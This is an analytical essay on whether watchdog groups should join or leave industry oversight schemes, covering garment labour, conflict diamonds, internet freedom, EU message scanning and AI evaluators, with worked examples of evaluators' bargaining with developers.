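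Student activists organised the Worker Rights Consortium in the autumn of 1999 as an alternative to the Fair Labor Association. By its founding conference in New York on 7 April 2000, it had 44 member colleges, nearly all of which had joined in the previous six weeks during a wave of campus protests, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *WRC members gather for first official meeting* (2000). The University of Pennsylvania had left the Fair Labor Association that February after a nine-day sit-in but had not joined the consortium. The Worker Rights Consortium's conference minutes (2000) list Schilling among those who spoke about its model.

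The new body still had to settle the make-up of its board and the part companies should play. The Columbia University Senate's *Report from Columbia's Delegation on the Worker Rights Consortium Founding Conference* (2000) describes working groups on both questions. Relations with its rival later improved enough that, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Codes Update Number 11* (2002), the two explored common ground with a third monitoring scheme in Brussels in April 2002.

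In 1998 the companies could do without the unions. They faced a much greater threat once universities could leave too, because universities controlled licences that the companies wanted. UNITE's exit therefore probably mattered less than universities having an alternative. This does not show that garment workers earned more as a result.

The Labor Rights Fund eventually moved towards the unions' position. Its *Future of Fashion* (2019) discusses multi-stakeholder initiatives in a chapter headed "Fatally flawed" and proposes enforceable agreements with brands as the solution. This is evidence against the idea that taking part had permanently softened the group, though it does not prove that its board was wrong to join in 1998, when the partnership offered no such agreement.

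### Diamonds: the Kimberley Process

Diamond sales helped pay for several African civil wars in the 1990s. The Kimberley Process was launched in 2003 to keep these "blood diamonds" out of the legal trade. Joining is voluntary, but members must pass national laws and control imports and exports of rough diamonds. By 2011 more than 75 countries were taking part.

Global Witness, a British campaign group, first exposed the trade in conflict diamonds in 1998 and played a key role in setting up the Kimberley Process. It then became an official observer of the scheme as part of a coalition of non-governmental groups. The World Diamond Council represented the diamond industry.

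Inside the scheme, the coalition spent years asking governments to close loopholes and to act on human rights abuses linked to diamonds. The second demand was difficult because the scheme defined conflict diamonds as stones that rebel movements sold to fund wars against governments, which excluded diamonds linked to violence by a government's own forces.

This gap mattered most in Zimbabwe. In 2008 the army seized the Marange diamond fields, killing around 200 miners. The coalition wanted the Kimberley Process to respond to such abuses, and in June 2011 coalition members walked out of a meeting in Kinshasa in protest. Global Witness said afterwards that it was no longer confident that the scheme was willing or able to break the link between diamonds and abuse. The scheme still went on to authorise exports from two companies at Marange.

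Global Witness left the Kimberley Process that December. In *Global Witness Leaves Kimberley Process*, John Campbell, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the Marange decision as the immediate provocation, but the group's grievances went back further. Its founding director, Charmian Gooch, said the scheme had failed three tests: Marange, the trade in conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, and open rule-breaking by Venezuela, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Kimberley Process left in the lurch over diamond dispute* (2011). She added that after nearly nine years, most consumers still could not be sure where their diamonds came from.

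The industry responded politely but made no concessions. Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, agreed that the system was imperfect but said that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged", according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011). A trade publication was blunter, accusing Global Witness in a headline of failing both the scheme and the public.

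Izhakoff's remark is true of any seat that someone gives up, but the coalition had been fully engaged for years without winning the reforms it wanted. Fair Jewelry Action's *Some Thoughts On Global Witness, The Kimberley Process And All That* made a better argument for staying. It judged Global Witness's criticisms "99% accurate" but rejected the group's description of the scheme as outdated. It argued that the scheme was ineffective but still had powers that members could make work.

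When Global Witness left the Kimberley Process, it promised to keep working with the coalition that stayed to reform the diamond trade (Global Witness, 2011), so the campaign had people both inside and outside the process. But the process continued without its best-known critic, and the departure brought no matching concession on Marange.

Global Witness's threat to leave the Kimberley Process was probably weak from the start. Member countries had written the controls into law, so exporters needed a Kimberley certificate whether or not the group approved of the scheme. Its departure could embarrass governments but not stop shipments. The group also had no rival certificate to offer jewellers, whereas the students had offered universities another monitoring body.

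### Internet freedom: the Global Network Initiative

In 2006, relations between internet companies and human rights groups were very bad. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about the journalist Shi Tao that led to his arrest and conviction, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine. The Global Network Initiative, founded in 2008, promised to help companies protect privacy and free expression when governments pressured them.

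By 2013 its members included Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and Facebook, as well as human rights groups, investors and academics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, had joined at the beginning after months of delicate negotiations.

The companies were supposed to speak candidly with EFF and the other non-company members in confidential meetings, and to give them an honest audit of each company's policies and how it applied them. In the meetings, rights experts would describe the dangers that vulnerable people faced, and companies would explain how far their systems could protect them. EFF had also wanted the initiative to take public positions faster and more plainly, but had long doubted that a body with such mixed membership could do so.

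US National Security Agency documents made public in 2013 revealed how far the American government had interfered with the companies' security. The companies could not legally discuss the secret orders they had received. In its resignation letter of 10 October, EFF (2013) said it could no longer sign joint statements that depended on shared knowledge of the companies' products. It did not believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses a government had secretly created.

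EFF resigned on unusually friendly terms. It did not accuse the initiative of bad faith, and it acknowledged that the companies wanted permission to disclose more. It credited the initiative with much of the improvement since 2006, including the transparency reports that many large companies by then published, and it supported other groups' wish to stay. From then on it preferred to deal with companies directly and to publish what it knew under its own name, "with our own provisos".

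EFF said it would not feel comfortable taking part until the United States had seriously reformed its surveillance programmes. Only the government, not the initiative, could do that, so the letter was hardly a threat. Leaving protected the value of EFF's signature, because a group that signs a statement about evidence it cannot see is asking the public to trust the companies while appearing to have checked the evidence itself.

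The other rights groups had a reasonable case for staying, because they could still use the initiative to press for reform. On 1 November the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013) backed a call by six companies, four of them members, for more transparency and stronger privacy protections. Three weeks later the initiative signed a wider coalition's letter to Congress. EFF's departure may have added some pressure, but the leaked documents had already given everyone involved a strong reason to act.

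After EFF left, Labowitz and Posner (2016) announced in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* that their university centre was leaving too. The same person can reasonably stay in one scheme and leave another, as Michael Posner did. In 1998, when the unions walked out of the clothing agreement, he was head of the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights and defended the agreement as an important first step.

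### MSI Integrity's review of 40 schemes

The non-profit MSI Integrity spent a decade studying multi-stakeholder initiatives and published its conclusions about 40 of them in July 2020 as *Not Fit-for-Purpose*. Each initiative had a governing body with several kinds of member, international standards that affect human rights, and some way of assuring the public that members comply, such as monitoring, company reports or grievance procedures. The researchers looked at the scope of each initiative's standards, how it checked compliance, how it handled complaints and what evidence existed of its effects.

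They concluded that "this grand experiment has failed". They found that the schemes did not effectively hold companies accountable, protect people from abuse or give victims a remedy, and they called for stronger regulation. They still valued the schemes as places to learn, hold discussions and build trust between companies and other groups. EFF had said something similar about the Global Network Initiative, even as it left.

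Because the review covers many schemes, it is better evidence than any single resignation story, and it shows that the problems were not peculiar to diamonds or clothing. However, it cannot easily show what would have happened without the schemes. If companies in a scheme still abuse workers, the scheme has not solved the problem, but conditions might have been worse without it. To measure that difference, researchers would need to compare members with similar companies that had not joined, and companies that volunteer for scrutiny may differ from the rest in other ways.

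The review started a debate. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a reply in *Rethinking MSIs* arguing against burying these initiatives yet ("Not so fast"). According to the reply, the review appeared in a year when the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement had exposed "fatal weaknesses of national and global governance". Weak government is a large part of the case for voluntary schemes. Harvey made the same argument in 1998, defending the clothing agreement as a way to improve conditions where neither the law nor collective bargaining was effective.

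Much of the disagreement arises because people compare the schemes with different alternatives. The schemes look poor next to an enforced law but rather better next to no scheme at all. MSI Integrity's conclusion that people should not rely on them to protect human rights is persuasive under either comparison. It is less clear that a watchdog should refuse to join one, because a member group can learn things from the inside while telling the public not to treat its membership as proof of good conduct.

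### What carries over to AI

In all three cases, the watchdogs that stayed and those that left wanted much the same thing but disagreed about whether the scheme could deliver it, which was hard to know in advance. The founders who left found that the scheme could carry on without them, at least for a while, and that it kept some of the credibility they had given it. An AI evaluator should expect a developer to go on mentioning a past review after the relationship ends. Its contract could at least require the developer to give the date and limits of the review whenever it mentions it.

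The largest difference from AI is how much a group can still find out after it leaves. Global Witness exposed the diamond trade five years before the Kimberley Process existed. Garment workers can talk to an investigator away from the factory, so a monitor does not always need the company's permission to learn about their conditions. An evaluator that stops working with a developer loses access to the logs, the internal models and most of the staff interviews. It can still test released models, but leaving limits its investigations far more than it limited those of Global Witness.

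The Global Network Initiative is the closest comparison, because there too the important evidence was inside the companies. The White House has not published its rules for examining AI models before release, and EFF's problem could recur if officials gave a developer secret instructions. An evaluator might then approve the developer's safety controls without knowing about those instructions. The evaluator could reduce this risk by asking the developer to state, for each report, whether any legal order had limited what it disclosed. Some orders would forbid even that statement, so the evaluator should tell readers if the developer declines to make it.

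EFF was also able to publish its reasons for leaving. An evaluator whose contract covers confidential information may have to leave without explaining why, and Hirschman thought organisations learned least from this kind of exit. Outsiders might assume that the project had ended. A clause that lets the evaluator announce its departure and describe the dispute in general terms would make its threat to leave more credible, and a developer with nothing to hide would give up little by agreeing.

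Evaluators have one advantage over the clothing unions, because the companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors and few organisations can do the work. If a respected evaluator refused, the developer might struggle to find another that the public would trust. This advantage depends on evaluators not rushing to replace one another, and it will shrink as more firms enter the business. No group of AI customers has yet done what the universities did, although large businesses and government departments could by refusing to buy models without a credible outside review.

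There is also less agreement about what a good AI safety review would look like. Everyone in the clothing partnership knew what a higher wage was, even if the companies did not want to pay it, whereas AI developers and evaluators are often still working out how to test for a danger. By Hirschman's reasoning, this uncertainty favours staying and arguing as long as the developer is responding to criticism, because detailed criticism could improve the tests.

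The Global Network Initiative now also works on AI. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan et al., 2026) describes a "participation paradox" at the international AI summits, where organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, these groups could not attend on the day that India's prime minister addressed heads of state and senior executives. A group in this position would lose very little by leaving, but its departure would also do little harm to the organisers.

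### Why three cases cannot give a rate

UNITE, the Interfaith Center, Global Witness and EFF do not fit the definition of co-optation, since each gave up its role rather than soften its demands. But these cases provide almost no evidence of how common co-optation is, because they are well known as a result of someone publicly resigning and explaining why. A co-opted group would have stayed, said less each year and left no resignation letter. Selecting cases by public departures therefore makes co-optation look rarer than it is.

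Three cases would be too few to estimate how often watchdog groups are co-opted, even if someone had picked the cases at random and followed one group in each. If 63% of all groups in such schemes were co-opted, a random sample of three groups would still contain no co-opted ones about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 5% threshold, finding none in three could therefore rule out only rates above roughly 63%. MSI Integrity's larger sample does not solve this problem, because it counted schemes and not the groups inside them, and a scheme can fail even if every watchdog in it keeps complaining loudly.

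A proper estimate would need a list of every group that joined a set of schemes, including obscure groups and those that never left. Researchers would record what each group demanded before joining, how hard it pressed those demands some years later, and what it had won for the people it represented. Gamson did something like this for American protest groups. For AI, researchers could start now by archiving evaluators' public positions before the evaluators sign their first contracts.

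## When division weakens a campaign and when it helps

A split like the one in the clothing campaign may help campaigners. If one group negotiates while another protests outside, a company may face more pressure than either group could apply alone. But the company can also use the split to deal only with the group that asks for the least.

### Telling fragmentation from healthier divisions

Fragmentation happens when groups with overlapping aims divide and stop acting together, or act against one another. Other kinds of division can be better. Groups can share out the work, so that one tests models, another explains the results to legislators and another goes to court. They can disagree honestly after looking at the same evidence. They can also compete, which is healthy when evaluators try to win work by designing better tests but unhealthy when they do so by asking less of the developer.

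Three questions help to identify fragmentation:

1. Do the groups still share information?
2. Do they hold some minimum demands in common?
3. Do they refrain from undercutting one another?

One group undercuts another if it makes the other's demand easier to refuse, either by accepting less or by attacking the other group's motives. Explaining why a demand is mistaken does not count as undercutting, even if a developer later quotes the explanation.

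A campaign that fails on all three questions is fragmented. If it fails on only one or two, deciding whether it is fragmented takes some judgement. Groups may stop sharing information only because one of them has signed a confidentiality agreement, without doing each other any harm. Undercutting is more serious because it can stop a group from winning something it otherwise would have won.

There is some evidence that variety helps a movement. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, studied 292 national black organisations active in the United States between 1955 and 1988. They measured variety with the Simpson index, which is the chance that two organisations picked at random use different tactics (or pursue different goals):

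S = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each *p* is the share of organisations using a given tactic. S would be 0 if every organisation lobbied, and 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 if half lobbied and half marched. Olzak and Ryo found that a greater variety of goals led to more protest, while a greater variety of tactics made the movement more likely to get the policies it wanted.

However, the index measures only how much groups differ, not how they treat each other. Lobbyists and marchers get the same score whether they plan together or loathe each other. The finding is therefore a good reason not to worry about variety, but it is weak evidence about the effects of fragmentation.

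Too many groups may also be a problem. Olzak and Ryo cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's finding that black organisations competed harder for scarce resources as their numbers grew after 1965, and that this competition led to conflict. AI watchdogs that rely on the same few donors could face the same problem even if there are far fewer of them.

Some groups can hold a varied movement together. *Waves of Contention* (2015), which compares the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, describes conservative organisations that link the movement to officials and moderate ones that connect the conservatives with the radicals. The moderates cannot play this role if either side stops trusting them.

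### How an invitation can divide groups

An invitation to join a review can damage trust between groups even if the host doesn't intend it to. Because the host chooses who joins, a group left out may suspect that it was too critical, while the invited group believes it was simply the best qualified, and both could be right.

The insiders then learn things they are not allowed to repeat. Suppose two watchdogs have jointly demanded that a developer switch off a model it uses internally. If one joins a review and finds that the model is worse than either thought, it cannot warn its ally, which may waste months on the wrong complaint. If the evidence is reassuring and the insider drops the demand, its ally may well suspect co-optation.

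Outsiders can judge the insiders only on public results. If an insider privately persuades a developer to delay a risky training run, it has achieved something important, but its allies see only a year of meetings and a bland report. They may come to think the group is useless, and its members may resent what looks to them like ingratitude.

A watchdog can reduce the damage by telling its allies, before it signs, what it will ask for and what it will have to keep secret. It could also ask the host to let it publish how many of its recommendations were accepted, without describing them. This count is a crude measure, since ten trivial recommendations count for more than one important one, but it gives outsiders some evidence of the watchdog's influence.

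### Three evaluators and one developer

An invented example shows how a developer can gain from evaluators' differences without doing anything underhand. A developer wants an outside review because its customers would trust the model more, and values this at 10 units. Evaluators can ask for up to four terms: publishing without approval, interviewing staff in private, testing internal-only models, and disclosing any redactions. Each term costs the developer 2 units. Three equally competent evaluators offer to do the work, but they insist on different minimum terms:

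| | Terms it insists on | Cost to the developer | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator A** | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| **Evaluator B** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Evaluator C** | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The developer picks C. If A had been the only evaluator, the developer would have granted all four terms, because it would still have gained 2. The public has therefore lost three protections that the developer was willing to grant. The developer would have accepted a fuller review rather than go without one, though C may sincerely believe that the choice was between a limited review and none. By next year, A and B may have lowered their terms to get any work.

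If all three groups agree to ask for exactly three terms, the developer gains 10 − 6 = 4 whichever one it picks. It therefore goes ahead, and the public gets three protections instead of one.

The agreement could also backfire. If the developer valued a review at only 5, meeting three terms would be a greater burden than the review was worth, so it would refuse the review, even though it would have accepted C's single term. Evaluators have to guess how much a developer wants their approval, and if they guess too high, the public may get no review.

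A shared minimum is hard to maintain even when it is set at the right level. C has the least reason to join, because without the agreement it gets the work every year. Suppose a one-term review is worth 4 to C, and a three-term review is worth 9 because C can find and publish more. If C joins and wins a third of the reviews, it averages 9 ÷ 3 = 3 a year, less than the 4 it gets by staying out. A and B could persuade C to join by sitting out enough reviews for it to do half of them, which would be worth 4.5 a year. But competition law often forbids businesses to share out work like this, so they would need legal advice first.

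A has a different problem. It must drop one of its four terms, and some of its supporters may call that a surrender. All three also have to trust one another. If contracts are secret, C can agree to three terms and then never ask for the private interviews. A fourth firm outside the agreement can offer to do the review while asking for only one term.

The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 listed minimum conditions, but individual researchers signed it, and their signatures do not stop their employers from accepting less. Donors could probably do more. If the main funders of A, B and C made the three terms a condition of their grants, C would risk losing funding if it accepted fewer. This wouldn't restrain a commercial firm that doesn't need grants. A law setting the minimum terms would bind everyone, including the developer. That is one reason an evaluator inside a review might still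 campaign for such a law.

### Radicals outside and moderates inside

Some scholars and activists argue that division can strengthen a movement. Radicals outside a negotiation may make the moderates inside it look reasonable, and an opponent may grant the moderates' demands to avoid dealing with the radicals.

This is a positive radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied such effects in the American civil rights movement, defines them in *Radical Flank Effects* as the ways radical groups' actions harm or help the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate ones. Whether a group counts as radical depends on how far outsiders accept its aims, language and tactics as legitimate. White Americans had once regarded the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) as radical, but by the late 1960s it looked moderate beside newer groups.

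Haines's 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, traces the income that seven organisations, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, received from outside sources such as foundations, churches, companies and government between 1952 and 1970. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957. After 1965 it fell for the two most radical groups, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income.

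He also pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which Congress passed during a racial crisis and which met long-standing demands of moderate groups.

The income figures are weaker than this summary suggests. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) notes that 46% of the figures were estimated or missing, and criticises Haines for not explaining how he chose the seven organisations. Haines credited the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable, but gave no income figures for either. Even with perfect accounts, the cause of any increase in donations would be uncertain, because donors may have given more to the NAACP for its own achievements.

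### Testing the effect by experiment

An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the moderate group the same while changing the radical one. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two such experiments with Americans recruited online, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis for the climate experiment in advance.

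Each participant read about two groups. The first had either a moderate or a radical aim and used either moderate or radical tactics, which made four versions. In the climate experiment, the moderate aim was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins, and the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

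The table shows the moderate group's average ratings. The animal rights experiment used a 7-point scale and the climate experiment a 100-point one.

| | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal rights: support** | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| **Animal rights: identification** | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| **Climate: support** | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| **Climate: identification** | 53.8 | 59.0 |
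| **Climate: willingness to act for the group** | 48.9 | 53.1 |

All the differences were statistically significant but small. The gain in support was about 0.14 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers varied) in both experiments, and it did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents. Participants who read about radical tactics also saw the moderate group as less radical, and Simpson and colleagues think this contrast produced the extra support.

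Radical aims had much less effect than radical tactics. They did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment, though they made participants in the animal rights experiment identify with that group slightly more. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts what a group does more than what it writes in a mission statement. If so, a campaign that demands a halt to AI development but only collects signatures may do little to make an evaluator look moderate.

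The researchers acknowledged that the design probably favoured a positive result. Participants read about one group straight after the other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. In real life, people may hear about the two groups months apart and confuse them. Every participant also read about two groups, so the experiments compared having a radical neighbour with having a moderate one, but not with having none.

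A larger limitation is that the participants were members of the public, not companies. In the example of the three evaluators, suppose that protests outside make the developer value a respectable review at 14 units instead of 10. It would then gain 6 by granting A all four terms but 12 by choosing C, so it would have no reason to pick A. The radicals' pressure would make the developer want a review more without improving the terms. If the evaluators held to a shared minimum, they could use the same pressure to raise it.

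### Evidence that radicals do harm

Radical tactics usually hurt the group that uses them. In the animal rights experiment, they lowered support for that group from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Such tactics therefore help a campaign only if the moderates can win something and the radicals can withstand becoming unpopular. The tactics in these experiments included violence, which no watchdog should use.

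The evidence conflicts on whether the harm spreads from a group to its wider cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Protests that people saw as "harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both" made them identify less with the cause. The 2022 experiments found no such damage to people's wider views on animals or the climate.

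Even the 2022 results contain a hint of guilt by association. In the climate experiment, participants who read about radical tactics thought other people would favour the moderate group, and this raised their own support for it. Once the researchers accounted for that, the remaining effect of the radical tactics on support was negative. Some participants seem to have held the radicals' behaviour against the moderates, though other reactions outweighed this. A company could try to strengthen the association by telling journalists that its moderate and radical critics were the same people.

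Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested the effect in *The Radical Flank*, using invented newspaper articles about a protest over sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants) and a protest against fracking in the United States (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the catering experiment. In the fracking experiment it lowered support for the radicals instead. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. A watchdog cannot count on radical groups to increase its support, and it should probably keep a visible distance from any that turn violent.

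### The European dispute over scanning private messages

The European Union has been negotiating a law against online child sexual abuse since May 2022. The European Commission's proposal would let an authority order a messaging service to scan users' messages for images of abuse or for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. An order could last up to 24 months for images and 12 for grooming, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, whose title is critics' name for the law. Separate temporary rules have let companies scan messages voluntarily since 2021.

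Child-protection and privacy groups have campaigned against each other throughout. Talks on extending the temporary rules broke down in March 2026. Patrick Breyer, a privacy campaigner and former member of the European Parliament, called this a "triumph" for civil society, according to The Brussels Times' *End of 'Chat Control'?* (2026). A coalition of more than 60 organisations working against child sexual abuse called it an alarming and irresponsible step backwards, according to dnoticias.pt's *Mais de 60 organizações acusam UE de falhar combate ao abuso sexual*. Both camps are part of civil society, so a politician could not have pleased civil society as a whole.

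Parliament then rejected the extension by 307 votes to 306, and the rules lapsed on 3 April. In July more members again voted against them than for them, but the rules returned anyway. By December Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo were scanning voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

Each camp relies on its own evidence. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, emphasises how many cases scanning finds. According to the IWF's *The petition no one would sign*, reports of abuse from EU services fell by 58% in 18 weeks after one large platform stopped scanning in 2020. Privacy campaigners emphasise mistakes. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reported that more than 600 scientists warned in December that nobody can reliably detect new abuse images or grooming with error rates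 below a few per cent. A system that wrongly flagged 2% of innocent messages would raise 20,000 false alarms per million. The IWF's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, has dismissed such objections as "misconceptions". But both camps' main points could be true, because a system can find many abusers and also accuse many innocent people.

The camps also don't agree on a minimum position. In a letter described in dnoticias.pt's *Centenas de organizações exigem nova lei europeia contra abuso infantil online*, 247 organisations called large-scale detection essential. *Children deserve a secure and safe internet*, a petition from the European digital rights network EDRi, asks legislators to oppose the whole regulation and cites 124 organisations that do. One of its arguments is that children themselves need privacy. Some child-protection groups accept this too. *Do we really have to choose between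 child protection and privacy online?*, a promoted article in The Brussels Times about the work of the children's rights network Eurochild, called the choice between safety and privacy misleading.

Parliament's negotiators have offered a possible compromise that would make companies scan the messages of suspects but not everyone else's. The German Bar Association could accept something similar if a judge ordered each scan and the scans covered only known abuse images. But Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the problem.

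The IWF's campaign is the clearest case of undercutting. In it, the IWF shows a mock petition to "make it easier for child sexual abuse to spread online" and says Parliament could decide to do that. This makes the privacy groups' position look indefensible without answering their best arguments, though the IWF does not accuse them of wanting more abuse. Privacy groups have used harsh language too, above all "mass surveillance", but with that phrase they attack the measure more than its supporters' motives.

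The dispute therefore fails on all three questions, but anyone who calls it fragmentation should first name the aim the groups share. They are badly fragmented if that aim is to keep children safe online, but the privacy groups are fairly united in protecting private messages and have had some success. A round of talks in September ended without a deal on scanning (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*), and Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, gave part of the credit to pressure from civil society. The two camps sincerely want different laws, and sharing more information might make them politer without bringing them to agree.

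The division has still helped others. While it lasted, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to scan. By the start of December, negotiators were discussing a deal that would extend voluntary scanning and add wider detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, called the idea ridiculous because it would add new measures to mass surveillance instead of replacing it.

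If both camps had backed scanning for suspects as a minimum, while still arguing about everyone else, negotiators would have found such a deal harder to defend. That might not have been enough, because most member states thought limiting scanning to suspects would make the law ineffective.

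## Splits among AI watchdogs

The two camps in the European dispute over message scanning wanted different laws and would have disagreed even if no company or official had invited them to take part in anything. AI watchdogs have also split over joining company bodies, helping to write official rules and testing developers' models, but cooperation was not necessarily the cause. It caused a split only if the groups agreed beforehand and would have kept agreeing without it. It deepened a split if they already disagreed and the terms of cooperation, such as secrecy, made the disagreement worse. If they would have disagreed just as much anyway, cooperation only exposed the difference.

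### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to develop good practice with researchers and civil society. The digital rights group Access Now joined about three years later, with some reservations. It wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to accompany them.

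Access Now stayed in the Partnership on AI for about a year. In its resignation letter of October 2020, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. The Partnership had more than 100 members by then, though, and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change among tech companies*.

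Access Now and the Partnership on AI also disagreed about method. Access Now wanted red lines, or outright bans on certain uses of AI, and above all a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. The Partnership had published a policymakers' guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology.

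Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that her organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed out that Facebook and Microsoft had joined a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos), and said other work had influenced companies she declined to name. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

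Her point about time was fair, but outsiders could not check the influence on unnamed companies, and a research contest requires little of a technology company. The Partnership had also shown that it could take a firm position when it opposed the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial, though this may have been harder when large members sold the product in question.

The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were all still members when Access Now left, and all three had led or supported campaigns for facial recognition bans, so membership had not silenced them. Access Now had a different reason to worry. Readers could easily assume that a human rights group agreed with the Partnership's policy papers, because the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to them. The Partnership therefore exposed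 a disagreement about red lines that had existed from the start, rather than turning the rights groups against one another.

### Thomas Metzinger and the EU expert group

Red lines had already caused trouble in Brussels. The European Commission asked 52 experts to write ethical guidelines for AI, which it presented in April 2019. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 26 of the experts came from companies or their lobbying associations, ten came from consumer and civil rights organisations, and only four were experts in ethics.

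Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, drafted the red lines with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to delete "red lines" from the whole document. The final text refers to "tensions" between principles, which an organisation should weigh and document.

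This account comes from Metzinger and from Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC. Pachl put much of the blame on the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

In extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. He also described them as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant cultivating an ethical debate to delay regulation.

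Metzinger also stayed in the group. A year later, he and Coeckelbergh, who was also still a member, criticised the Commission's next proposals in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, which asked whether the group's ethicists had been a fig leaf. Speaking out publicly suggests that Metzinger had not been co-opted, though it did not bring the red lines back.

The group's meetings exposed an existing conflict between industry and its critics. The critics agreed with each other on red lines, and Bergmann helped draft them, so not everyone from a company opposed the critics.

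### The European code for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice describes how they can do so. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025 with comments from more than 1,000 participants, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Civil society groups disagreed with the drafters mainly over which risks a developer must examine.

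The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, put child sexual abuse material, intimate images made or shared without consent, and risks to fundamental rights in an appendix of matters that developers might consider. Sixteen groups and individuals involved in the drafting protested in a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They feared that a developer could now choose which of these risks to look for. Outside assessors would then check only the chosen risks, so even a very good assessor might never examine the others.

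The letter answered three arguments for the draft:

1. The drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks cited had set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse material.
2. Harms to rights arise more clearly in the products that other companies build on a model, so those companies should deal with them. The signatories replied that the Act makes the model's developer responsible as well, and that the way a developer trains a model affects these risks.
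3. Only unusually powerful capabilities can create a systemic risk. The signatories replied that a model's wide reach can create one too.

The second argument has some force, since whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on how an employer uses it. But a small company that builds an app on someone else's model can do little about what the model learned in training. On the third, the legislators who negotiated the Act supported the signatories. According to Eunews' *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025), they wrote to the Commission that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention". Later statements of intent do not settle how a court would read the law, but these made it harder for the drafters to claim that the Act required the change.

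Pulse-Z, a news site, reported that a few academics and charity staff had already been considering a walkout because they felt nobody was listening. Karine Caunes of Digihumanism, a centre for AI and digital humanism, told the site that a process which only looked fair would be "pointless". Digihumanism nevertheless signed the joint letter, in which the signatories said they were still arguing over the code in detail.

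Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, left the negotiations on the European AI Code of Practice on 2 April. It complained that the draft failed to protect people's right to information and that technology companies had far too much power over the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information and that his organisation would not play the "useful idiots".

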